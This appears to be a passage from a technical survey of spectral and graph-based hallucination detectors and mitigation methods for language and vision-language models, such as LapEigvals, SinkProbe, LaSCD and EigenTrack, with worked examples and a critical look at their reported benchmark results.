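The commute distance, which von Luxburg also covers, is the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one node to another and back. At each step, the walk follows an edge with probability proportional to its weight. From the region, the walk goes to "cat" 90% of the time.

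Dirichlet energy is a sensible measure when the signal consists of hidden states, because low energy then means that strongly connected tokens have similar representations. The ranking is backwards here because the signal is a contrast that gives the two nodes different values, whatever the model has computed about them.

A claim that hallucinations have "higher energy" is therefore ambiguous unless the formula and the signal are specified. This matters for Sarkar and Das, who write the diffusion distance and the Dirichlet energy side by side in one equation and cite both in deriving their total energy. Their bounds use $\exp(-2\tau L)$, which is equivalent to doubling the diffusion time. For a diffusion measure, $\lambda_2$ sets the upper bound and $\lambda_{\max}$ the lower one, the reverse of Dirichlet energy. At $\tau = 1$, with the single factor $\exp(-\tau L)$, the bounds for both words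 are 0.22 and 0.89.

### What detectors turn into a graph or matrix

Detectors apply this mathematics, or something close to it, to several kinds of data:

- Tokens can be the nodes, with attention weights as the edges. Attention between two tokens goes only one way, whereas the Laplacian above needs symmetric weights. Noël therefore averages each attention map with its transpose. If "cat" attends to an earlier image token with a weight of 0.6, the edge between them has a weight of 0.3. A token's attention to itself has no effect, because it cancels in $D - W$.
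- Hidden states can be signals on such a graph, or they can form a matrix of their own.
- Sampled answers to the same question can supply the rows of a matrix, with one hidden-state vector per answer. EigenScore uses this approach.
- Image, text and audio nodes can share a single graph, as in the framework of Sarkar and Das.

The meaning of an eigenvalue depends on the matrix. A large second eigenvalue of a Laplacian means that the nodes are well connected, whereas each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of hidden states is the variance along one direction, so large eigenvalues mean that the vectors are spread out.

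Results from a graph also depend heavily on how the researcher chooses the edges. Shuman and colleagues placed the same signal on three graphs with the same nodes but different edges, and its Dirichlet energy was 0.14, 1.31 and 1.81. If the weights come from the model itself, they can contain its mistakes. Suppose the model misread the picture and linked the region to "dog" with a weight of 0.9 and to "cat" with a weight of 0.1. The eigenvalues would be the same, but the figures for "cat" and "dog" in the table of measures would all swap places, so the diffusion distance would make "dog" look like the grounded word.

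## Detectors that use the spectrum of attention maps

An attention map gives a weight to each link between a token and the tokens before it, so researchers can treat it as a graph without choosing the edges. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, did this for text-only models. They suspected that hallucinations may involve bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens, which the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian can help reveal. Their detector, LapEigvals, is a classifier trained on these eigenvalues.

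### How LapEigvals works

The model first answers a question, and the program saves the attention map of every head in every layer. Each map covers both the prompt and the answer. For each map $A$, the program calculates a degree for every token. The attention that a token pays to itself and earlier tokens always adds up to 1, so using that total would give every token the same degree. Binkowski and colleagues use the average attention that the token receives:

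$$d_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{u \ge i} A_{ui}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens that can attend to token $i$, which includes token $i$ itself and all later tokens. The Laplacian is $L = D - A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the degrees.

The program keeps the $k$ largest eigenvalues from each map, with $k$ between 5 and 100. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads, so at $k = 100$ one answer produces 67,200 numbers. Principal component analysis reduces these numbers to 512 by finding the directions in which the answers differ most. Logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of the 512 numbers into a probability that the answer is hallucinated.

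### Results on text-only question answering

Binkowski and colleagues tested three models on six question-answering datasets. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare each answer with a reference and label it as hallucinated, not hallucinated or unclear, then discarded the unclear ones. A hallucination in these tests is a wrong answer, usually a factual error rather than a mismatch with the input.

They compared LapEigvals with three other scores computed from the same maps. AttentionScore adds up the logarithms of the maps' determinants and needs no training (a determinant is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues). AttnLogDet gives the same log-determinants to a trained classifier. AttnEigvals trains a classifier on the eigenvalues of the attention maps themselves, with no Laplacian. These are the AUROCs for answers sampled at a temperature of 1:

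| Dataset | AttentionScore, Llama-3.1-8B | AttnLogDet, Llama-3.1-8B | AttnEigvals, Llama-3.1-8B | LapEigvals, Llama-3.1-8B | LapEigvals, Llama-3.2-3B | LapEigvals, Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.812 | 0.821 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.589 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.874 | 0.828 | 0.836 |
| NQ-Open | 0.556 | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.827 | 0.693 | 0.826 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.538 | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.791 | 0.757 | 0.795 |
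| TriviaQA | 0.532 | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.541 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.829 | 0.787 | 0.777 |

LapEigvals came first in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Its average lead over AttnEigvals was about 0.03. It lost on TruthfulQA with all three models, but the researchers tested on only a fifth of that dataset's 817 questions, so the differences there could easily be chance.

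The scores for both eigenvalue methods may be slightly too high. Binkowski and colleagues tried five values of $k$ and reported the best result, but they describe only a training set and a test set. If they chose $k$ on the test set, they gave these methods a small advantage over AttnLogDet, which has no $k$.

The statistical test offered as motivation is weaker evidence than it appears. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the ten largest Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly between hallucinated and correct answers in 91% of heads, compared with 80% for the log-determinant. But the test counted each eigenvalue as a separate observation, so the eigenvalues had ten times as many data points as the log-determinant, which makes it easier for a small difference to reach significance.

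The results were more robust to changes in the set-up. Across four different prompts on TriviaQA, the AUROC stayed between 0.882 and 0.895. LapEigvals with only five eigenvalues per head also did better than AttnEigvals with 100, and classifiers that used every layer did better than those that used only the best one.

When Binkowski and colleagues trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, it lost about as much accuracy as the other methods did. All of the methods transferred poorly to TruthfulQA. Moving a trained classifier to another model is even harder. Its inputs are tied to particular heads and layers, so the researchers say it can't be used on a model with a different number of either.

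### The eigenvalues are on the diagonal

No token can attend to a later one, so every entry of an attention map above the diagonal is zero. The Laplacian is triangular too, so its eigenvalues are just its diagonal entries, which are much simpler than the word "spectrum" suggests. Binkowski and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that reading the eigenvalues off the diagonal saves computation.

Take an attention map for three tokens:

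$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first token receives 1 from itself, 0.6 from the second token and 0.7 from the third, so its degree is 2.3/3, or 0.77. The second receives 0.4 from itself and 0.1 from the third, which gives a degree of 0.25. Only the third token can attend to itself, so its degree is 0.2. Subtracting $A$ from the diagonal matrix of degrees gives

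$$L = \begin{pmatrix} -0.23 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.6 & -0.15 & 0 \\ -0.7 & -0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Token | Average attention received | Attention to itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.77 | 1.0 | −0.23 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each eigenvalue is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it pays to itself. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, connect this to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention although they carry little meaning. The marker at the start of the text is a typical sink. Researchers already had a measure for this, the sink score $s_i$, which is the average attention that token $i$ receives. The eigenvalue is therefore

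$$\lambda_i = s_i - A_{ii}$$

The average includes the token's attention to itself. Separating out that term gives the equivalent formula $\lambda_i = \frac{n_i - 1}{n_i}(\bar{a}_i - A_{ii})$, where $\bar{a}_i$ is the average attention from later tokens only. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is positive if later tokens attend to token $i$ more, on average, than it attends to itself.

### What remains of the graph explanation

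These eigenvalues lack the properties that make a Laplacian spectrum informative about a graph. Two of them are negative, which is impossible for an ordinary Laplacian with positive edge weights. The number of zero eigenvalues in an ordinary Laplacian equals the number of separate pieces of the graph. Here the last token always contributes a zero because no other token can attend to it, even when the tokens are well connected.

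The eigenvalues also don't depend on which token attends to which. Suppose that in one head, the word "cat" puts 0.5 of its attention on the cat patch and 0.1 on the sofa patch, while "sofa" does the reverse. If the two words swapped these weights, "cat" would attend more to the sofa patch and "sofa" more to the cat patch. Each patch would still receive the same total attention, and no token's attention to itself would change. The map's eigenvalues would therefore all stay the same, even though a detector of ungrounded words ought to respond to the swap.

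The eigenvalues of a directed graph depend on its cycles. In a causal attention map, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the only cycles are the links from tokens to themselves. A bottleneck between the prompt and the answer therefore wouldn't appear in the eigenvalues the way it would in those of an undirected graph.

Binkowski and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the transformation to the Laplacian was the crucial step, because LapEigvals did better than AttnEigvals. The diagonal suggests more specifically that the improvement comes from the choice of degree, which includes the attention each token receives. The eigenvalues of the attention map are its diagonal entries, each token's attention to itself. If the researchers had defined the degree as the total attention a token gives, every degree would be 1 and each Laplacian eigenvalue would be 1 minus the token's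 attention to itself, so the Laplacian would add almost no information.

Text length could also influence the detector through the degrees. Binkowski and colleagues divide by $n_i$ to make the degrees independent of length, but this doesn't fully remove the dependence. If each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, so that only the length varies, the fifth-largest eigenvalue is −0.038 with 10 tokens and −0.0002 with 100. A classifier could use such differences to estimate the answer's length.

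Neither paper includes answer length as a baseline. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answer length had an AUROC of about 0.64 when a language model supplied the labels. Most LapEigvals figures are well above that, so length probably doesn't explain them entirely, but it could account for some of the advantage.

### SinkProbe

If the useful part of the eigenvalue is the attention received, a detector could leave out the subtraction, as SinkProbe, the detector in the 2026 paper, does. It feeds the $k$ largest sink scores from each head to a logistic regression classifier without compressing them first.

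The change affects which tokens the classifier receives information about. In the three-token example, the first token has the highest sink score but the lowest eigenvalue. The first token of any text can attend only to itself, so its attention to itself is always 1 and its eigenvalue can never be above zero. LapEigvals therefore tends to leave the start marker out of its largest eigenvalues, while SinkProbe nearly always includes it because it is usually the strongest sink.

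Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on four text-only models and seven datasets, two of them made up of mathematical word problems. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers, except for one of the mathematics datasets, GSM8K, where a program checked them. The researchers divided each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn. The results for Mistral-Nemo, the largest of the four models with 12 billion parameters, were:

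| Dataset | AttnEigvals | LapEigvals | Lookback Lens | MTopDiv | SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| NQ-Open | 0.730 | 0.765 | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| TriviaQA | 0.815 | 0.860 | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.878 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.779 | 0.806 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
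| UMWP | 0.826 | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.841 | 0.876 |

Lookback Lens compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. MTopDiv treats strong attention as a short distance and measures the total length of the shortest tree of links that connects the answer's tokens to the prompt.

SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, but in 21 of those 23 it beat the next-best method by less than 0.015. The standard deviation across the five test parts ranged from 0.003 to 0.07, depending on the method and dataset. All the methods used the same five parts, which makes the comparison fairer than these standard deviations suggest, but many of the individual wins could still be due to chance. SinkProbe's average lead of about 0.02 over LapEigvals is more consistent.

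MTopDiv helps test the graph explanation because, unlike LapEigvals, it depends on which tokens attend to which. It did better than LapEigvals in 20 of the 28 combinations but worse than SinkProbe in 25. Classifiers therefore usually did at least as well with SinkProbe's plain average of attention received as with MTopDiv's measure of how the answer connects to the prompt.

The new tests also show that some of the 2025 figures were unstable. LapEigvals had an AUROC of 0.829 for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA in the first paper and 0.757 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.068. The untrained AttentionScore rose from 0.532, barely above chance, to 0.678 for the same model on TriviaQA. The two studies used different sampling temperatures and judges, but the first paper also reports a score near chance for AttentionScore at the lower temperature, so the change in temperature is unlikely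 to explain the increase.

Both studies excluded answers that the judge couldn't classify. The second study excluded 25% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers to NQ-Open for this reason, so the AUROC doesn't measure how the detector would handle refusals and vague answers.

### Why sinks might predict wrong answers

Binkowski and colleagues propose that when a model hallucinates, its attention shifts from being spread over the input to being concentrated on a few sinks, and it relies more on patterns learned in training. To find out which sinks matter, they trained a version of the classifier that sets most of its weights to zero. For Llama-3.2-3B, this version used between 38 and 228 of the 6,720 sink scores, depending on the dataset. The middle and final layers contributed most.

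A sink doesn't necessarily affect the model's output. When a token attends to others, the head adds up their value vectors, which carry the information that each token passes on:

$$O_u = \sum_{i \le u} A_{ui} V_i$$

A token that attends to a sink receives almost nothing from it if the sink's value vector is close to zero, however large the attention weight. In the two datasets for which Binkowski and colleagues plotted attention outputs, hallucinated answers often had larger outputs than correct ones in the layers that mattered most to the classifier, but some layers did not fit this pattern. They call the signal correlational and suggest disabling attention heads to test whether reducing sinks also reduces hallucinations.

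The highest-scoring sink was nearly always in the prompt, while lower-ranked ones were more often in the answer. In both places, most of the top sinks were special markers, spaces, punctuation or words that mark the answer's format. If wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones or formatted differently, a classifier could learn that difference from the sink scores rather than anything specific to hallucination.

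A further problem for multimodal models is that both detectors sort their values and discard the tokens' identities, so the classifier has no information about whether a heavily attended token is an image patch showing a cat or a full stop. The tests don't show whether this would matter, because none of the models received images or sound.

The 2026 paper also presents sink scores as the common element in several earlier detectors. The relation is exact for LapEigvals but much looser for the others. Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that sink scores have no algebraic relation to Lookback Lens and are only coupled to it, because attention that goes to a sink can't go elsewhere.

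### Graphs with symmetric weights

Noël's two papers avoid the triangular matrix by averaging each attention map with its transpose. In the three-token example, this gives edge weights of 0.3 between the first and second tokens, 0.35 between the first and third, and 0.05 between the second and third. The ordinary Laplacian of this graph is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & -0.30 & -0.35 \\ -0.30 & 0.35 & -0.05 \\ -0.35 & -0.05 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix}$$

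and its eigenvalues are 0, 0.42 and 0.98. These do depend on the pattern of connections, so exchanging the attention of "cat" and "sofa" would usually change the spectrum.

Averaging discards the direction of attention. A link from an answer token back to the prompt is treated like any other link of the same weight, even though information can only have moved from the prompt to the answer. Averaging also doesn't remove attention sinks. If most tokens attend strongly to the start marker, the graph resembles a star centred on that marker, and the second eigenvalue may largely measure how strong the links to it are. A detector of this kind would have to be compared with plain sink scores to show that the graph adds anything. Noël's *Geometry of Reason* covers only text models.

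### LaSCD and the roughness of attention over an image

Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* that attention patterns help detect hallucinations in multimodal speech models, although the benefit depends on the model and the detector needs training for each task.

For images, *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces LaSCD (Laplacian-Spectral Contrastive Decoding). LaSCD uses the Laplacian of the fixed grid of image patches, not of an attention graph. Each patch is linked to its neighbours above, below, left and right, and the attention weights are the signal on this grid. Despite its name, LaSCD computes no eigenvalues.

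When the model is about to choose a word, LaSCD takes the attention from the current position to each image patch and arranges the weights as a square picture. It then applies a filter used in image processing to find sharp changes:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

At each patch, the filter sums the attention on the four neighbours and subtracts four times the attention on the patch itself. The result is zero wherever attention is uniform. For each head, LaSCD takes the square root of the sum of the squared results, then averages over the heads to get the layer's energy. Apart from the edges of the picture, each head's value is $\lVert Lx \rVert$, where $L$ is the grid's Laplacian and $x$ is the head's attention map. The square of this norm weights each component of the signal by $\lambda^2$, whereas Dirichlet energy weights it by $\lambda$, so sharp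 changes count for more than they do in Dirichlet energy.

The energy depends on more than whether attention is scattered. The table shows the energy of one head for some simple patterns, away from the edges of the image:

| Attention pattern | Total attention to the image | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Even over a block of 2×2 patches | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Even over four patches far apart | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| All on one patch | 0.4 | 1.79 |
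| Even over a block of 2×2 patches | 0.8 | 0.98 |

Scattering the attention raises the energy, as Cao and colleagues intend. But concentrating it all on one patch gives twice the energy of the scattered pattern, and that focus could be right if the model is about to name a very small object. A compact block also has more energy than the scattered pattern if its attention is doubled. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the score combines the shape and amount of attention.

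They also prove that adding random variation to a pattern raises its expected squared energy. Their proof starts from an uninformative pattern, such as nearly even attention. Attention that correctly picks out an object would also have more energy than that pattern, so the proof doesn't establish that hallucination causes high energy.

### The evidence on detection

Cao and colleagues illustrate the method by asking LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat is under the batter's body. The right answer is "no", but the model answers "yes" with a probability of 58%. They run the hidden state at each layer through the output head to see which answer it makes more probable. Around the layer with the highest energy, "yes" overtakes "no" and its probability begins to rise. At the layer with the lowest energy, "no" is briefly more probable. The total attention to the image stays high throughout, so too little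 attention to the image can't explain the error.

They then examined questions that a model had answered wrongly in a subset of MME, a yes/no benchmark. The lowest-energy layer favoured the right answer in 43% of these cases, compared with 7.7% for the layer with the most attention to the image. The hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher for the highest-energy layer than for the layer with low attention to the image.

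Random guessing on a yes/no question would be right half the time, so 43% is no better than chance if the layers' answers were limited to "yes" and "no". The 7.7% may be low partly because the researchers selected only cases where the final answer was wrong. In the cricket example, attention to the image peaks at the layer that produces the final answer. If that is common, the layer with the most attention would nearly always be wrong in this sample.

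The sample contains only hallucinations, and calculating an AUROC or a false-alarm rate would also require the energies for correct answers. LaSCD uses energy to choose a layer, and every output has a layer with the highest energy, whether or not the output is hallucinated. LaSCD therefore isn't a detector in the usual sense, which would score hallucinated outputs higher than faithful ones.

### The evidence on mitigation

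LaSCD's main purpose is to change the model's choice of words. It takes the scores $z^{\text{peak}}$ that the highest-energy layer would give to each word and subtracts a fraction of them from the final scores $z$:

$$\tilde{z} = (1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^{\text{peak}}$$

Cao and colleagues usually set $\alpha$ to 0.1. In the earlier example, the final scores were 3 for "laptop", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cushion". If the peak layer gave "dog" a score of 4 and the other words 1 each, the new scores would be 3.2, 1.8 and 1.0, and the probability of "dog" would fall from 24% to 18%.

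This is a small correction. When the model always picks the highest-scoring word, a rival can replace a wrong word only if the wrong word's lead over it at the peak layer is more than 11 times the final lead. In the cricket example, if "no" had the remaining 42%, "yes" would need to lead by about 3.6 at the peak layer for the answer to change.

For captions and HallusionBench, LaSCD also adds a fraction of the scores from the lowest-energy layer, scaled by how confident that layer is. DeCo and MemVR also work during generation. DeCo uses the predictions of intermediate layers, and MemVR feeds visual information back into the model when the model is uncertain. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5's captions of COCO images.

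| Method | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 50.0 | 15.4 | 77.1 | 100.6 |
| MemVR | 47.6 | 13.8 | 79.6 | 101.5 |
| DeCo | 42.8 | 12.6 | 76.7 | 103.4 |
| LaSCD | 40.6 | 11.8 | 77.6 | 100.0 |

LaSCD lowers the share of captions with an invented object by 9.4 points. Caption length and recall barely change, so the gain doesn't come from writing less. LaSCD's lead over DeCo is 2.2 points, which would be weak evidence of a real difference if Cao and colleagues used the usual 500 images.

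On POPE, LaSCD raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 79.8% to 87.2%. The next-best method, DMAS, reached 86.8%, and this 0.4-point difference is much smaller than the effect of POPE's labelling errors. When the absent objects in the questions were plausible ones, LaSCD scored 83.5%, slightly below two other methods.

With LaSCD, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on HallusionBench rose from 41.5% to 46.2% on single questions, and from 8.1% to 13.8% across all versions of an image. Guan and colleagues report that random guessing scores 46.0% and 15.6% on these measures, so despite these gains, LLaVA-1.5 does about as well as chance.

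For video, Cao and colleagues report that Video-LLaVA's overall score on the VideoHallucer benchmark rose from 0.197 to 0.522. But that is higher than the model's score in any of the five categories they list, the best of which is 0.410, so it can't be an average of them. The mean of the five categories rose from 0.17 to 0.28, about the same as for the competing method SELF-PEP.

General ability did not decline in these tests. LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet, which measures a mix of visual skills, rose from 27.5 to 33.4, and its MME perception score rose slightly.

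None of this establishes that energy locates hallucinations, because subtracting the scores of almost any intermediate layer might help. Cao and colleagues tested several other ways of choosing the layer. The table gives the mean of the two CHAIR rates for LLaVA-1.5:

| How the layer is chosen | Mean of CHAIR_s and CHAIR_i |
|---|---|
| No correction | 32.7 |
| Total attention to the image | 30.4 |
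| Always layer 20 | 29.0 |
| Entropy | 28.8 |
| First differences between neighbouring patches | 27.6 |
| Energy along a single row of patches | 26.4 |
| Energy over the square grid (LaSCD) | 26.2 |

Always using layer 20, without measuring energy, gives 3.7 points of LaSCD's 6.5-point improvement. Choosing the layer by energy adds the other 2.8, so it does seem to help. Treating the patches as one long row breaks most of the vertical links between neighbours but makes the result only 0.2 points worse, so their two-dimensional arrangement hardly matters. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that LaSCD detects attention scattered over the image.

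The image models in these tests, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and GLM-4V, date from 2023 and 2024. Cao and colleagues haven't tried the method systematically on much larger models, and they note that it suits models whose visual tokens keep the layout of the image. Most layers in the newer Qwen3.5 models have no attention map, so LaSCD would have far fewer layers to choose from, and LapEigvals and SinkProbe would get no values from those layers.

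## Detectors that use the spectrum of hidden states or of repeated answers

Detectors can also use hidden states, which every layer produces, even in models like Qwen3.5 where most layers have no attention map. Many of these detectors compute the eigenvalues of the hidden states' covariance matrix. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) explains that when a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the hidden states vary mainly in a few directions, and when the spectrum is flat, with eigenvalues of similar size, they vary about equally in many.

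### EigenTrack and the spectrum of noise

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) computes this spectrum repeatedly while a model writes. It joins the current token's hidden states at several layers into one vector, then stacks the vectors for the most recent tokens into a matrix. A window of 25 to 50 tokens works well. It then computes the eigenvalues of the matrix's covariance and summarises them in 22 numbers, such as the largest eigenvalues, the ratio of the first to the second, and the entropy of the spectrum. A small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, turns the sequence of these numbers into a hallucination score. The network needs labelled training data, but the detector needs only one answer from the model.

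Some of the 22 numbers compare the spectrum with the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues that pure noise would produce. Even when every direction has the same true variance $\sigma^2$, some directions look more variable than others in a finite sample. For $N$ random vectors of length $d$, with both numbers large and $q = d/N$, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between

$$\lambda_\pm = \sigma^2(1 \pm \sqrt{q})^2$$

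If the variance is 1 and there are four times as many vectors as dimensions, the limits are 0.25 and 2.25. An eigenvalue of 4 would then indicate real structure. Ettori and colleagues hypothesise that this structure weakens during hallucination, so that the spectrum moves closer to the noise law.

The law assumes independent entries, but the entries of hidden states are correlated. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, and each layer only adds a change to the previous layer's hidden state, so the joined vectors are repetitive. Suppose the program monitors eight layers with 4,096 numbers each and uses a window of 50 tokens. Noise would then produce 50 nonzero eigenvalues within about 17% of one another. Ordinary text is unlikely to do this, whether it is true or false. Ettori and colleagues argue that the normalisation inside each layer makes the law a good approximation, but normalisation doesn't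 remove correlations. Distance from the law may still be a useful input for a classifier.

In the paper's example from LLaMA-3B, the hallucinated text had larger leading eigenvalues, a larger median eigenvalue and higher entropy than the factual text. The first two differences would appear if the hidden states simply varied more overall, so total variance would be a good baseline.

EigenTrack's AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.941 across seven models. On LLaMA-7B it was 0.894, compared with 0.871 for LapEigvals and 0.810 for INSIDE, the method that introduced EigenScore. EigenTrack has an advantage in the comparison with INSIDE because it learns from labelled examples, whereas EigenScore needs no training.

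The labels are a bigger problem. Ettori and colleagues started with text passages from HaluEval and asked each model two questions about each passage, the passage's own question and an unrelated one written by LLaMA-8B. They labeled answers to the matching question as factual and answers to the unrelated one as hallucinated, and used LLaMA-8B to check the answers for consistency. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting that a question doesn't fit its passage. EigenTrack's AUROC rises sharply within the first few tokens of the answer. They interpret this as early warning of a hallucination, but a mismatched question could produce the same pattern.

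LLaVA-7B had the highest AUROC, 0.941. It received images, but these were photographs from another dataset, Flickr8k, which the researchers added to the HaluEval passages. The labels still depended on whether the question matched the text, so describing a dog that wasn't in the photograph would not have made an answer count as hallucinated. The result is therefore evidence about text questions in a model that was also given a picture. Even a classifier using the three least useful features reached 0.740 for LLaVA, which suggests that the two kinds of prompt are easy to distinguish.

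### Damping the directions linked to false captions

Pairs of captions for the same image provide a more direct way to study visual errors. Ali, Zoabi and Wolf (2025), in *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering*, used the LURE dataset, which pairs a model's hallucinated caption with a truthful one that people had verified. They ran both captions through a model with the image and averaged the hidden states over each caption. Subtracting the truthful average from the hallucinated one gives a difference vector $d_i$ for each image. The covariance of these differences is

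$$\Sigma_H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i d_i^\top$$

Ali and colleagues found that a few eigenvalues of this matrix were far larger than the rest in all three models they tested. They conclude that hallucinations have a consistent structure, because random differences would produce a flat spectrum. However, consistent differences in style or length between the two sets of captions would also produce large eigenvalues. A good check would be to repeat the calculation with two truthful captions of each image by different writers.

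Their method reduces the model's output along the directions with large eigenvalues. It multiplies the component along each direction by

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{1}{1+\alpha\lambda}$$

If $\alpha$ is large enough to shrink the leading direction to 10% of its size, a direction with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller keeps 92% of its size. Ali and colleagues build these factors into the weights of the later layers, so the corrected model runs as fast as the original.

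A follow-up, Ali, Zoabi and colleagues' *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026), also considers how much the truthful captions vary along each direction. If that variance is $\tau^2$, the factor becomes

$$\left(\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\lambda}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is a version of the Wiener filter, a standard way to reduce noise in a signal. A direction where the truthful variance is ten times the hallucination variance would keep 91% of its size. But the follow-up uses $\alpha = 60$ for LLaVA-1.5, and the same direction would keep only 0.3%. At that setting, the filter nearly deletes many directions, which is hard to reconcile with the paper describing it as a gentle alternative to deletion.

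Both papers report CHAIR on 500 COCO images, with captions of at most 64 tokens. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an invented object. All the results use beam search, which keeps several candidate texts as it writes and chooses the most probable.

| Model | 2025 paper, no filter | 2025 paper, spectral filter | 2026 paper, no filter | 2026 paper, Wiener filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
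| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.3 | 14.7 | 17.4 | 14.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 25.3 | 16.5 | 21.5 | 16.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 18.5 | 15.4 | 19.6 | 15.4 |

Both filters reduce the rate for every model, but the Wiener filter does no better than the simpler one. MiniGPT-4's rate without a filter differs by almost four points between the papers, which is more than the Wiener filter reduces the rate for LLaVA-1.5.

On POPE questions about plausible absent objects, the 2025 filter raised accuracy from 66.7% to 73.8% for mPLUG-Owl2 and from 74.0% to 75.5% for LLaVA-1.5. The paper gives a formula that sets $\alpha$ from a model's largest eigenvalue, supposedly without using test scores. The formula does not depend on the benchmark, yet the paper uses $\alpha = 70$ for captions and $\alpha = 6$ for POPE, with the same values for all three models.

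### Why suppression doesn't test detection

A filter changes everything the model writes, true or false, and doesn't score any of it. CHAIR scores can also improve even if the filter hasn't found what makes a caption false. In the 2025 paper's example, LLaVA-1.5 said a picture of purple fruit showed apples, oranges and bananas, which are all COCO categories. With the filter, it said the fruit resembled figs or dates. CHAIR has no category for figs or dates, so it wouldn't count either as an error even if both were wrong.

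The filter may also make the model name fewer objects. With the Wiener filter, the share of Gemma3-4B's captions with an invented object fell from 35.7% to 26.1%, but the average number of objects named per caption also fell, from 8.2 to 7.1. The share of named objects that were invented fell only from 8.0% to 7.3%. By a rough calculation, naming fewer objects accounts for about 60% of the drop in invented objects per caption. Ali and colleagues argue that the fall in object count is small compared with the fall in the share of captions with an invented object, but recall would measure more clearly what the model left out.

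Another of their results casts doubt on whether the filter specifically targets visual errors. A filter they built from HaluEval, which contains no images, still reduced Gemma3-4B's caption-level rate from 32.8% to 26.6%. The directions it damps may reflect a general tendency to add unsupported detail, but they could equally reflect how much the model writes.

Researchers could test detection by measuring how strongly the hidden states of new captions point along the leading directions and checking whether the hallucinated captions score higher. Neither paper reports an AUROC for such a score. Both show plots in which the hidden states of truthful and hallucinated captions form separate clusters, but this separation could also reflect differences in style between the model's captions and the verified ones.

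### Counting the meanings of repeated answers

Another family of detectors asks the model the same question several times. If it doesn't know the answer, its guesses are likely to vary. Suppose the question is "What is the cat lying on?" and the model answers "couch", "sofa" and "blanket". A graph of the answers has an edge between "couch" and "sofa", which mean the same thing, and no edge to "blanket". Its Laplacian is

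$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 0, 0 and 2. The two zeros correspond to the graph's two separate pieces, and so to two meanings. Lin, Trivedi and Sun applied this idea to text-only models in 2023.

One can also use the similarity matrix, with 1 for answers that mean the same and 0 for answers that don't:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

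Its eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the number of distinct meanings, and the size of each is the number of answers with that meaning. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any number of answers, provided the similarities are perfect.

In practice, similarities fall between 0 and 1. If "couch" and "sofa" have a similarity of 0.9 and each has a similarity of 0.2 to "blanket", the Laplacian's eigenvalues are 0, 0.6 and 2.0. Only one is zero, so counting zeros would give a single meaning. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix change less, to 1.98, 0.92 and 0.10. Errors in the similarities can still matter. With ten answers and errors of up to 0.1, Hoche and colleagues' bound allows each eigenvalue to shift by up to 0.95, almost as much as one answer contributes.

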